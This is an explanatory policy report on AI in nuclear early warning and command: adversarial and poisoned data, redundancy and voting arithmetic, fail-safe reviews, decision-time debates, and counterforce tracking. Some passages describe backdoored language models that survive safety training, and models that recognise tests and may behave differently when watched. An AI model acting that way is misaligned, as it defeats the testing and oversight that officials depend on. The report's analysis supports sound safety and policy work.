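A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile." A classifier that learns from examples adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts most of the examples correctly. This in effect draws a boundary between the categories, and the classifier sorts each new input by the side it falls on. The boundary depends on whatever patterns separated the training examples, which may not be the patterns a person would use.

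An attacker can craft an input that the network misclassifies. The changes may be too small for a person to notice. The network's confidence score may still be high, because it reflects how well the input fits the learned patterns, not whether the input is genuine. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this weakness was common to the neural networks then in wide use and had no known solution. Adversarial training, which adds deceptive inputs to the training examples, reduced the problem somewhat.

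An attacker who can reach the training data can instead poison it, so that the network learns a false association. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, which leaves the network behaving normally until an input contains a particular trigger, when it gives the answer the attacker wants. A test on 100,000 ordinary images could show 99% accuracy and still miss the backdoor, because none of the images contains the trigger. If the testers take their images from the same corrupted collection, they may mark the attacker's answers as correct.

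*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that poisoned data and adversarial inputs could distort early warning, and that such attacks could spread unnoticed because large models are so opaque. The memo cites no such attack on a real warning system.

### Testing, records and proofs

Testing a finished model is a weak defense against backdoors. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI and national security, describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic built language models with backdoors. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the backdoors survived later safety training, including adversarial training. Because the researchers controlled the training, the experiment does not show how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor. But it does show that a military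 could buy a compromised model, then test and retrain it without finding or removing the backdoor. The paper concludes that for high-stakes uses, it is important to understand what happened during training as well as test the outputs.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest cryptographic records that would let a government verify exactly which data went into a model. Their study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, is for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit. Such records could expose data that somebody swapped or altered afterward, but not an image that was already false when the engineers collected it.

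Another approach is to prove mathematically how a system will behave. In *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from CSIS, MIT doctoral student Andrew Fishberg argues that good average performance is not enough for NC3 because decision-makers need guarantees about the worst case. He writes that for certain classes of AI problems, it is becoming possible to prove that a system will never fail under standard operating conditions. Such a proof would be much stronger than a test because it covers every input within those conditions, including ones an attacker has searched for. But engineers have to define the conditions, and an attacker will look for inputs outside them. Natural events can also produce such inputs, as sunlight probably did in 1983.

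### The arithmetic of requiring agreement

Each of these defenses leaves gaps, so a second system could be a useful check on the first. Its usefulness depends on how often both fail together.

Suppose two systems each give a false alarm on 1% of watches (an invented figure). If they fail independently, both will give a false alarm on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of watches, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of each system's false alarms have a cause that affects both, such as an unusual reflection that neither had in its training data. The shared cause sets off both systems on 0.2% of watches. Each also gives false alarms of its own on 0.8% of watches, and these will sometimes coincide by chance. The total is

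0.002 + (0.008 × 0.008) ≈ 0.00206

or about 1 watch in 480. That is still nearly five times better than a single system, but joint false alarms are about 21 times as common as they would be if the systems were independent. Even a small overlap matters. If only 1% of failures had a shared cause, both systems would give a false alarm about 1 time in 5,000, twice as often as under full independence.

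Requiring agreement also means missing more attacks, as it does with two sensors. If each system independently misses 1% of real attacks, the rule misses about 2%.

A third system can reduce this drawback. Shaw and colleagues describe a "multi-model rule," in which several distinct models vote on whether an attack is under way. The table compares two rules, one requiring both of two systems to report an attack and the other requiring any two of three. Its figures for overlapping failures are based on the assumption that a fifth of false alarms and a fifth of misses have a cause that affects every system.

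| Rule | Overlap in failures | False alarms | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | – | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| Two must agree | None | 1 in 10,000 | About 2% |
| Two must agree | One fifth | About 1 in 480 | About 1.8% |
| Any two of three | None | About 1 in 3,400 | About 0.03% |
| Any two of three | One fifth | About 1 in 460 | About 0.2% |

Voting greatly reduces misses, which would appeal to a government that fears a disarming attack. But if a shared cause sets off all the models 1 time in 500, adding more models can't bring the false alarm rate below that. Once the rate is down to 1 in 500, engineers would gain more by finding and removing the shared cause than by adding another model.

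Officers also need to know how much the two systems' failures overlap. If the chance of an attack on any one watch is 1 in 100,000 and two independent systems both raise an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is about 9%. If the systems share a fifth of their failures, the chance is about 0.5%. An officer who wrongly believed that the systems were independent would overestimate the danger nearly twentyfold. Agreement between the two systems could therefore make automation bias worse.

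### Whether two systems can be independent

A second copy of the same software would add little protection, because both copies could fail in the same way. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Each aircraft had its own computers, but a software malfunction affected all eight at the same time.

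Depp and Scharre's version is better because it calls for different algorithms and different data. But two contractors may still build on the same open-source code or start from the same pretrained model. They may also hire the same specialists to label their images, in which case both networks will learn those specialists' mistakes.

The training data are harder to separate. Since nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, Shaw and colleagues expect developers to need synthetic data, which algorithms generate. One expert they interviewed urged great care in creating and validating it. If both systems learn from the same simulator, its assumptions about how a war begins will affect both. For example, if every simulated attack starts with hundreds of missiles, both systems may learn a version of Petrov's rule and classify a real attack that starts with five as a false alarm. Two teams could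 build separate simulators, but they would probably rely on the same intelligence about the enemy's forces and plans.

Engineers can measure some of the overlap by running both systems on years of recorded sensor data and counting how often both give a false alarm at the same time. With the numbers above, 10,000 watches should produce about one joint false alarm if the systems are independent and about 21 if a fifth of their failures are shared, a difference testers would notice. Missile tests and space launches can also show whether the systems tend to miss the same launches. Recorded data cannot show whether they would make the same mistake about an enemy's intent, or whether an unprecedented natural event would fool both.

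Deliberate spoofing needs a separate analysis because the errors an attacker causes are not random. An attacker who knows about both systems will look for an input that deceives both, and an input crafted for one neural network often works on another. The second system still makes the attack harder, especially if the attacker cannot obtain a copy to practice on. But a military could not assign a probability such as 1 in 10,000 to the attack's success, because it depends on the attacker's skill and knowledge.

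Different sensors probably provide more independence than different algorithms. Two programs that analyze the same satellite image will both receive false data if somebody has tampered with the satellite. If one program analyzes infrared data and the other analyzes radar data, an attacker has to falsify two physical measurements as well as fool two programs. A second algorithm is most valuable where a single AI system would otherwise process the data from both sensors, because an error in that system could undo the protection the two sensors provide.

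The second program also does not have to be a learning system. The rule-based software that already identifies missile launches has no training data to poison. False sensor data can still mislead it, but its weaknesses differ from a neural network's. Pairing it with a new classifier might provide more independence than buying two new classifiers. The military also already understands how the older software works.

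### Where the data come together

A single point of failure is a component whose failure can disable or mislead a whole system. According to CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), the degree to which AI becomes a single point of failure is a major factor in how risky a particular use is.

AI could easily become a single point of failure in early warning, because one of its main attractions is combining data from many sources. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data used to stay in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see it all together. Pathfinder has helped operators assess threats faster. But an error in the fusion software could reach everyone who uses the picture, however many sensors feed into it. The danger is smaller if operators still have access to the original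 sensor data and time to check it.

The American false alarm of June 1980 shows why the location of the second algorithm matters too. The sensors correctly detected no missiles, but a faulty chip corrupted the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. Two perfect algorithms analyzing the sensor data would have agreed there was no attack, but the display at Strategic Air Command would still have shown 200 missiles. To protect against such a fault, each algorithm's result would need its own route to the people who assess the warning.

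Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, calls a similar safeguard "containment," which means limiting how much of a military force one compromised part can control and ensuring that the parts do not all share one vulnerability. Torges is writing about automated forces that carry out orders, but the principle also applies to warning. Torges expects commanders to accept containment fairly readily because it protects their own control, whereas they often resist checks on their orders. If so, cost and delay are more likely than opposition from commanders to hinder the adoption of a second warning algorithm.

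### False information from outside the warning system

Shaw and colleagues describe how an enemy could get false information to a president without deceiving the warning software, such as through fabricated audio or video of a trusted person, or a set of false reports that seem to confirm one another. The purpose could be to provoke a mistaken retaliation or to make the president doubt a true warning. An enemy might also try to persuade the president that American forces were unreliable or disloyal and could not retaliate.

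Such information could affect how a president interprets a genuine alarm. As the Petrov example showed, the same alarm can mean a very small chance of attack or an even chance, depending on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. A convincing fake video of an enemy leader ordering preparations for war could shift the president's estimate by that much without any tampering with sensors. Two independent algorithms would not correct the error, because they would analyze sensor data and the error would be in what the president believed before the alarm.

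False information can also enter through the government's own staff work. One expert told Shaw and colleagues that a language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, which a president might take as proof that subordinates had already applied their judgment. The mistaken report about the Chinese ship in 2026 reportedly gained credibility in much the same way, although nobody intended to deceive anyone.

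These scenarios come from interviews with 32 experts and reflect a range of opinions, not a consensus. The study also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who expects AI to make it easier to insert false data into an enemy's systems than to detect it. If Geist is right, better detection software will help, but leaders will also need ways to check a claim directly with its supposed source. Shaw and colleagues recommend giving crisis communication channels with adversaries the same priority and investment as nuclear weapon platforms.

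### Fail-safe reviews and risk assessments

Somebody has to check whether two supposedly independent systems really are independent, and whether both feed into the same vulnerable link. NTI and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) have proposed different ways to do this.

NTI favors fail-safe reviews, which are periodic examinations of a country's whole nuclear weapon system for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorized use. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of the safeguards involved, including coded locks on weapons and the rule that no single person should be able to launch one. According to *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a summary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), Congress required an independent American review in a December 2021 law, and the review ended in 2024.

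NTI (2026) points out that an earlier American review, which reported in 1992, took place in very different conditions, when the threat of a massive surprise attack seemed to have virtually disappeared. Isabelle Williams, in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), also argues that past reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Backdoors in AI systems can survive testing, which is a good reason to doubt both assumptions.

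The FAS memo concentrates on AI itself. It wants several defense offices and the agency that maintains American warheads to write a standard risk assessment covering three dangers:

- For fabricated output, evaluators would measure how often a model produces false content under a wide range of realistic conditions.
- For automation bias, they would observe operators using the system while tired, distracted or under pressure.
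- For security, they would stage attacks on both the software and its operators, a practice known as red-teaming.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would carry out the assessments with STRATCOM. The memo also recommends adding that office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal.

| | NTI's fail-safe review | FAS's risk assessment |
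|---|---|---|
| Subject | The whole nuclear weapon system | AI in NC3 and in maintaining the warheads |
| Who does it | An independent group | The Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM |
| When | Periodically | When officials consider adding AI |
| Main weakness | May come too rarely for software that changes often | STRATCOM would help judge systems that it wants to use |

The two proposals would work best together. An FAS assessment could run both algorithms on the same data, count how often they fail together and have a red team try to deceive both at once. It could also test whether tired officers treat agreement between the algorithms as certainty. A fail-safe review could trace each result from the sensor to the president and look for places where the two routes meet. That might reveal a weakness like the one in 1980, which separate tests of each algorithm would miss.

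The fail-safe reviews would be too infrequent, since the two American ones ended 32 years apart. Retraining a model can change its behavior and create new overlaps with the other system, so every significant update would require repeating at least the joint tests. *Averting AI Armageddon* recommends including AI in oversight and reviews of the American arsenal.

Other governments could adopt fail-safe reviews without a treaty, because each country examines its own weapons. NTI and its partners have discussed the idea with experts and officials from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. A government could keep its findings secret, which makes a review easier to accept but gives its rivals little assurance that it has fixed anything.

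## The 2025 debate over whether AI would give leaders more time

A president facing a missile attack would have very little time to check a warning with a second algorithm or ask an officer to look again at the sensor data. Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue that faster software would leave people more time to think. Sarah Mineiro, who used to work at the Pentagon and now runs Tanagra Enterprises, made that argument to Scharre on 24 January 2025 in a CSIS debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems.

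### Where the minutes go

Mineiro put the time available in an attack by land-based missiles at 25 to 30 minutes. The table divides up a 30-minute flight, assuming that the missiles are aimed at American silos and that the president wants the option of launching before they land.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The enemy missiles lift off |
| By 3 | The warning system detects them |
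| 3 to 7 | Crews judge whether the warning is genuine and report it |
| 7 to 8 | Military leaders brief the president |
| 8 to 23 | The president consults advisers and decides |
| 23 | Last chance to order a launch that gets American missiles well clear |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

The times up to the briefing are from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), which gives three or four minutes for the crews and no more than one for the briefing. The deadline at minute 23 is based on a 1975 RAND report described by the National Security Archive (2019). RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, give two minutes for the launch process alone, so the deadline would be minute 28 if the missiles only had to leave their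 silos.

By this calculation the president has about 15 minutes, but only if the senior officers need no time to confer and the president answers the phone at once. Published estimates are lower. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives at most 12 minutes and expects much less. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist, estimated roughly six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three minutes at best. The estimates probably differ because they allow different amounts of time to check the warning and confer about it.

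Missiles from submarines near the American coast could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Subtracting the same seven minutes puts the deadline at minute 8, when the briefing ends, leaving the president no time to decide.

In practice, checking a warning may also take longer than the schedule allows. In two American false alarms, crews reportedly needed eight minutes to interpret confusing data, about twice the time allowed, and their superiors relieved them of duty.

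### What faster software could save

AI can't change a missile's flight time, so it could give the president more time only by shortening the eight minutes or so that detection, checking and briefing take. If it cut checking from four minutes to one, the three minutes saved would roughly double the time Lewis estimates the president would have, but would add only a quarter to the Union of Concerned Scientists' maximum of 12 minutes.

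Congress ordered a study of this problem in 2018. In the resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) concluded that even perfect detection would provide "only additional seconds or minutes" in a large attack. They thought the warning system could prioritize reducing false alarms instead. Their main exception was an attack aimed at the president, who might use an extra minute or two to escape and would then feel less pressure to launch immediately. They also supported better visual displays, because in the most urgent situations a president would probably learn what was happening from a voice or video conference.

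Faster analysis would help most with confusing alarms like the two that took eight minutes. If software had resolved the conflicting data in four minutes, the crews would have finished on schedule.

Scharre agreed that buying time was an admirable goal. His worry was that leaders might not know whether to trust an algorithm's prediction, in which case it would add to the confusion. A simple formula shows how this could use up the time saved. Let *s* be the minutes the software saves, *d* the minutes people spend deciding whether to believe it, and *r* the share of alarms in which they stop to ask. The average gain is

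s − r × d

If, hypothetically, the software saves three minutes and a discussion of its reliability takes six, the software saves no time on average once people have that discussion in half of all alarms. Nobody will question the software when it confirms what everyone expects, but people are very likely to question a surprising result. In those alarms, which matter most, the president would have three minutes less than without the software.

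Leaders could keep the three minutes by accepting the result without discussion, but then they would have no protection against automation bias. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, warns that a real crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. He wants senior leaders to study those influences beforehand. This seems right, because the software can save time safely only if its users already know when it tends to fail.

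Policy changes could give leaders far more time than software could. Brown and Lewis want the president to order the military to plan for retaliation over days, with alert forces used to provide time to confirm an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists would remove launch-on-warning options from the war plans and take silo-based missiles off alert. Chambers and colleagues reject giving up prompt launch, because an enemy has less reason to attack the silos if it knows they might be empty when its warheads arrive. They also note that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and that most American submarines on patrol would survive. A president willing to lose the silo-based missiles in a real attack would not have to decide by minute 23.

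Chambers and colleagues consider a massive surprise attack the least likely of the emergencies they studied. They think an enemy is more likely to use nuclear weapons in a regional war, which would give the president hours or days to respond. Staff would then have time to check an AI system's work, but saving three minutes would hardly matter. The time saved would therefore matter most in a surprise attack, when staff would have the least chance to catch the software's mistakes.

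### Mineiro's case for wider use

Mineiro argued that AI is appropriate almost everywhere in NC3, except for automatically releasing nuclear weapons with no human "on the loop," though she told the audience that she was probably exaggerating her position a little for the debate. "On the loop" usually describes a person who supervises a system and can stop it, which is weaker than requiring a person's approval. Read literally, her exception would allow a launch that a supervisor failed to stop. But she said repeatedly that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain a human judgment, so she probably did not mean this.

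Mineiro first argued that NC3 already uses AI, for example to design computer chips and to process the signals and images behind missile warning. Eight months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Much of this disagreement is probably about definitions. Mineiro used the definition in American law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That could include a lot of older software. Saltini and colleagues list several automated functions in modern NC3, including assessing threats, tracking the readiness of nuclear forces and composing launch messages once a person has made the decision.

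If this software counts as AI, Mineiro is right that AI is already there, but the software's record is little evidence of how well neural networks would do the same work.

She wanted computers to search huge amounts of data for unusual patterns, classify objects and calculate flight paths, so that people could spend more of the available minutes considering the consequences of a response. She also wanted AI for modeling, wargames and exercises, and pointed out that the agency responsible for American warheads had invested heavily in supercomputers to simulate the effects of nuclear weapons. AI is easier to defend in planning than in warning because planners have time to check the results, although they can still mistake a simulation's assumptions for evidence.

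By the end of the debate, Mineiro's position was narrower than the motion. She did not want generative AI to help devise a nuclear response, and she said AI became less effective and less appropriate as the decision to use weapons approached. These limits left mostly data analysis before a decision, plus planning. She also had no easy answer to automation bias and called for more research.

She argued that a person who uses AI remains accountable for the decision, and that everyone knows who can order a nuclear strike. Mineiro made her most important concession when the moderator, Heather Williams, asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to the information and something went wrong. She said they could not. This affects safety as well as blame, because engineers who cannot trace a mistake may not be able to stop it from happening again. After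 the false alarms of June 1980, engineers traced the fault to a single chip and could replace it.

### Scharre's standard of reliability

Scharre replied that AI cannot meet the always/never requirement. He guessed that a system might give the right answer 80 or 90 percent of the time, which could be good enough for reading X-rays but not for nuclear command.

In 1979 and 1980, American operators held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about possible missiles. Software that judged those signals with 90% accuracy would make 150 to 200 mistakes a year. At 98% it would make 30 to 40, and at 99.9% one or two. These figures estimate how often people would have to overrule the software, not how often it would cause an accidental war, because other sensors and human operators would probably catch most of the mistakes.

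Scharre said nuclear command needs "zero tolerance for failures," but nobody has shown that the present system meets that standard either. He acknowledged its poor record. In 2007 the Air Force lost track of six nuclear missiles for 36 hours while a crew flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned both debaters, suggested an automated reminder might have helped. Scharre agreed that such simple checks could be useful.

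No false warning has led to a nuclear launch, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. American missiles have been on alert since 1962. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 64 years to 2026 without one would be

0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53

So the record cannot rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes a similar point about the space shuttle. Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA's managers put the risk of disaster at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle program eventually had two fatal accidents in 135 flights.

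It is fairer to judge the software by whether people make fewer dangerous mistakes with it than without it than to expect perfection. Scharre's comparison with self-driving cars shows why this would be hard to find out. Developers improved the cars by driving them on the real roads where they would be used. Some crashed, and Scharre doubted that anyone could have made them safe without accidents. In January 2025 he thought they might already be safer than human drivers, who kill about 30,000 people a year on American roads. Nuclear command operators, by contrast, can practice only in exercises, and one real failure could be catastrophic.

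This argument applies more to judging an attack than to detecting a launch. Engineers can test detection software by running it alongside the existing system during real launches, without letting it influence anyone. But they cannot measure how well software would advise a president during a nuclear war.

Scharre's main concession came when an audience member asked whether he would still object to AI whose decisions people could understand. He said this would be a "gamechanger," but that it was a long way off. He meant that engineers could look inside the network, see why it gave a particular answer and adjust it. A language model can already give reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it.

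### Lin's test for particular uses

Mineiro and Scharre argued about AI in NC3 as a whole, but ended up accepting or rejecting particular uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, starts with particular uses. He considers it absurd to let AI decide on a nuclear launch and harmless to let it complete words in a staff report. Most serious proposals fall between the two.

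Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision. But Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 proposal came close, because software would have identified an attack and carried out a response the president had chosen in advance.

For the uses in between, Lin gives six conditions that make an application less risky. The table applies them to maintenance, recommending a response, and confirming a missile launch. The first two are among Lin's own examples, and the third was closer to what Mineiro wanted.

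| Condition | Predicting which parts will fail | Confirming a missile launch | Recommending a nuclear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | A few minutes | Minutes in a surprise attack, perhaps days in a regional war |
| The right answer is clear | Yes | Yes for a launch, no for its purpose | No |
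| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Yes, if the older software stays | Yes, if staff can still plan without it |
| Something can limit the damage | Yes | A different kind of sensor | Very little, since nobody can recall a launched missile |

Lin does not combine the conditions into a score, because they measure different things. An application that meets more of them is more likely to make sense. The conditions support Scharre's opposition to AI recommendations about nuclear use. They also give Mineiro a reasonable case for software that confirms launches, as long as the older software and the second sensor stay in place.

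Lin's example from 1979 shows how warning software can mislead leaders even when it works as intended. The false warning of a massive Soviet strike that November came from a training tape that someone had loaded into a computer handling real warnings. A realistic exercise contains the data a real attack would produce, so Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have reported an attack and given leaders false confidence. Someone had to look beyond the data to realize that they came from a tape.

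That depends on where the AI system gets its data. Software with its own connection to the satellites and radars might have flagged that those sensors had detected nothing. But the designers would have had to anticipate this, and the staff would still have had to work out why two systems disagreed.

Lin also sees uses for AI that would strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, including financial trouble and drug use. AI could search the incoming records and flag cases for a person to review. This use meets most of Lin's conditions, although wrongly flagging someone could damage their career.

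Finally, Lin argues that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command separately from the weapons it helps to control. If the United States gave up its silo-based missiles, for example, the same software error would be less likely to start a war.

### The debate in late 2026

In the debate, Scharre said that AI systems are "effectively blind" when they face something outside their training data. This is no longer true of the most capable models, which now solve research problems that are new to them. An early example came four months after the debate, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and repeatedly improve them. It found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11-dimensional space. The previous record was 592, so the models could not have memorized the answer.

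Such results also undermine Lin's claim that machine learning only reorganizes what people already know, unless reorganizing includes discovering things nobody knew.

Scharre's objection still applies to the small classifiers that a warning system might use to tell a missile from a cloud. A much larger model's ability to do mathematics does not help a network trained only on infrared images handle unusual sunlight. The larger models would face difficulties in a nuclear crisis that they do not face in mathematics, where problems are stated completely and accurately and other mathematicians or a computer can check the proof. In a crisis, some of the information may be false, the enemy is trying to hide its plans, and nobody can check a judgment about the enemy's intentions before the deadline.

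Mathematicians can also ignore a model's failures. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, and it improved on the best known solution for about a fifth of them. The other attempts did no harm, whereas a president who acted on bad advice could not reverse the decision.

Scharre also feared that an AI system might appear reliable in peacetime and then fail in a war, because peacetime data differ from the conditions of a real conflict. Another concern is that newer models often identify situations as possible tests. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes written, during safety tests, that it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it identifies a possible test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

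The problem could be especially bad in nuclear command. Every large missile attack that American warning crews have seen on their screens was an exercise or an error. A model that had learned this might therefore mistake a real attack for another exercise. It might also give cautious advice in exercises but different advice in a crisis it classified as real. More realistic exercises would not completely solve this, because a model that cannot tell an exercise from an attack may still guess that it is in an exercise.

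This failure is hypothetical, and a model may behave the same even when it identifies a situation as a likely test. But testers would find it hard to be sure, because they would have to observe the model in a situation it did not identify that way.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps can leave out things that influenced the answer. An officer who reads them may still not know how the model assessed a warning, so these models are not the explainable AI that might change Scharre's mind.

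Mathematicians can partly avoid this problem because they can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Warning software could allow a more limited check by showing the officer which sensor readings it used. The officer could then compare those readings with the original data in the three or four minutes available. This would help confirm that a missile had been launched, but the readings could not show why the enemy launched it.

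## The 2025 CNAS report on nuclear rivalry among the United States, China and Russia

CNAS published *Averting AI Armageddon*, by Jacob Stokes and three co-authors, in February 2025 for foreign-policy readers who do not specialize in nuclear weapons or AI. Stokes and his co-authors argue that China's growing arsenal is turning a nuclear order led by Washington and Moscow into a more volatile one with three leading powers, while all three are bringing AI into their armed forces. The report covers AI in warning and command. It also covers how software can make nuclear war more likely even when it works as designed, for instance by convincing a government that an enemy could find and destroy all its weapons.

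### Three arsenals

The Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 operational nuclear weapons in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 in 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. A dossier from the American Foreign Policy Council (2026) suggests that these estimates are much too low. It puts Russia's total at 4,600, including 2,000 non-strategic weapons, which mostly have shorter ranges and suit regional wars. The United States is replacing or modernizing nearly every part of its strategic forces, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that all three countries are trying to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

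Two nuclear rivals can settle for equal numbers of weapons, but three cannot each have as many as the other two combined. If A, B and C are the sizes of the three arsenals, and A = B + C and B = A + C, then C must be zero. A government that fears its two rivals will act together may still want as many weapons as they have combined, and according to the CNAS report, Beijing and Moscow are coordinating more.

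To deter an attack, a country needs enough weapons that would survive one, even if its rivals have more. China's buildup could therefore make the balance safer in one respect. If insecure states take more risks with automation, as the theory holds, a more secure China would take fewer. Much depends on where China puts the new weapons. Silos can't be hidden the way submarines and truck-mounted missiles can, so a government that relies on silos has a reason to launch on warning.

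Evidence about military AI is thinner. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon organization that takes up the CNAS argument, cites an analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) as documenting China's use of AI in managing its warships. The analysis also covers India, which has to consider both Chinese and Pakistani forces and falls outside a three-country account. Russia's best-known projects are Poseidon and the Moscow control center that combines conventional and nuclear information. The Pentagon uses AI mainly for planning, intelligence and office work.

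### The three factors, applied to a missile tracker

Stokes and his co-authors sort the risks into three areas: NC3, the structure of the nuclear balance, and entanglement. The structure of the nuclear balance means what weapons each country has and whether they would survive an attack. Entanglement is the overlap of conventional and nuclear forces or support systems.

The CNAS report argues that the danger of any use of AI depends on three factors: the role of humans, the degree to which AI becomes a single point of failure, and its effect on the balance between offense and defense. These factors apply, for example, to a system that combines data from many satellites to track truck-mounted missiles. Such a system could use all four types of military AI that the report lists: a classification model to pick out launchers in images, a predictive model to estimate where each one is heading,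 a generative model to draft the intelligence report, and an autonomous drone to follow the launcher.

**The role of humans.** An analyst who checks every sighting would catch many of the software's mistakes. If the software recognizes nearly all of a country's 100 launchers but also mistakes 1% of 10,000 similar trucks for launchers, for example, about half its sightings will be false. The delay for checking matters little in peacetime, but in a war the launcher may have moved before the analyst finishes. A military that wanted to attack launchers would therefore be tempted to drop the check.

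Like Pathfinder, NORAD's data-fusion system, a program that tracks launchers by combining satellite data could be a single point of failure. A bug or a clever decoy could distort the whole picture, however many satellites supply the data. An attacker who trusted that picture might start a war and miss some of the launchers. A government using the same program to watch for signs of an enemy attack might see launchers leaving their bases when none had moved.

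The tracker helps the attacker if it can find launchers faster than their crews can hide them. But the crews can use AI too, to plan routes around satellite passes or design decoys. A tracker can also calm leaders. Horowitz and colleagues point out that better insight into an adversary's operations could reassure them that no attack is coming.

Human checks and backup systems make mistakes less likely, but they would not reassure the country whose missiles the system was tracking, because a tracker that never made mistakes would threaten that country most. For this kind of system, the balance between offense and defense probably matters most.

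### Finding missiles and submarines

Even if a president kept full control of every American weapon, Beijing could put its missiles on higher alert out of fear of American tracking software. Most proposed nuclear uses of AI are similarly indirect. CSIS's *Left of Launch* lists intelligence and warning among four priority areas, all far from the decision to launch.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, explains that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today because the attacker does not know where all the enemy's launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough. *Averting AI Armageddon* is one of several works that examine whether AI could change this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate.

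In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz explains how this might work. On land, drones could watch continuously while algorithms merged their data with other intelligence quickly enough to follow launchers in near-real time. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to detect submarines on their way to patrol. The US Office of Naval Research has already used large collections of ocean data to try to train software to outperform people at tracking tasks.

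After finding a mobile launcher, an attacker still has to hit it before it moves away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the launcher drives at 40 kilometers an hour, a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers, and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If staff need 10 minutes to process and relay a sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within about 27 kilometers when the missile lands. Covering that circle would take at least 79 warheads. If AI cut the processing time to one minute, the attacker would still need at least 47. Faster analysis would therefore help much less than basing weapons nearby, or tracking the launcher until the last moment and steering the weapon toward it.

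The attacker would also have to destroy almost all of the defender's launchers. The table assumes that the defender has 100 launchers and that each attack on a launcher succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

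Even with a 99% success rate against each launcher, the attacker would probably face retaliation. In a real attack, the strikes would not be independent of one another, for the same reason that two warning algorithms may not be. If one tracking program guides every weapon, the attacker is more likely to destroy every launcher than the table shows, but also more likely to leave many intact.

The blogger pimpale goes furthest in arguing that these obstacles could be overcome. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could produce better detection, more precise missiles that kill fewer civilians, and defenses against the missiles that survive. The defenses would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect strike. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and defenses stopped 80% of them, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would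 have a 37% chance of escaping retaliation instead of 0.6%. The United States is pursuing a large missile defense program, Golden Dome, and Congress required regular briefings on it in the December 2025 defense policy act, according to the Arms Control Association. Chinese and Russian planners have reason to make such calculations even if Golden Dome never works that well.

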